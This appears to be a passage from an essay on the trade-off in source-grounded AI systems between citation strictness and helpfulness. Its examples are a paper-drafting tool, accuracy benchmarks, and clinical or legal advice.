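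Strictness also produces more gaps. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a tool for drafting scientific papers, instructs its model to cite only papers the user has supplied, even if its confidence that another exists is high. Where those papers don't cover a topic, the model must leave a placeholder describing the missing evidence. This suits a scientist who can find that evidence, but it is much less helpful to someone who wants an answer now, unless the system can search for the evidence itself.

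The loss of a model's ability to draw inferences is harder to measure. The small drop in accuracy in *RSAT* and the larger one in REAL are both on questions with a known answer, so they don't show how much worse a model becomes at giving advice. A clinician whose patient doesn't quite match the guideline needs advice that accounts for the difference, but a system that must support every detail with a quote can only repeat the guideline.

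The right degree of strictness therefore depends on the task. In a legal brief or a summary of a trial, an unsupported sentence does harm, and a missing one is usually easy to notice. In advice for someone like the 50-year-old with chronic migraine, being too strict may leave out information she needs.
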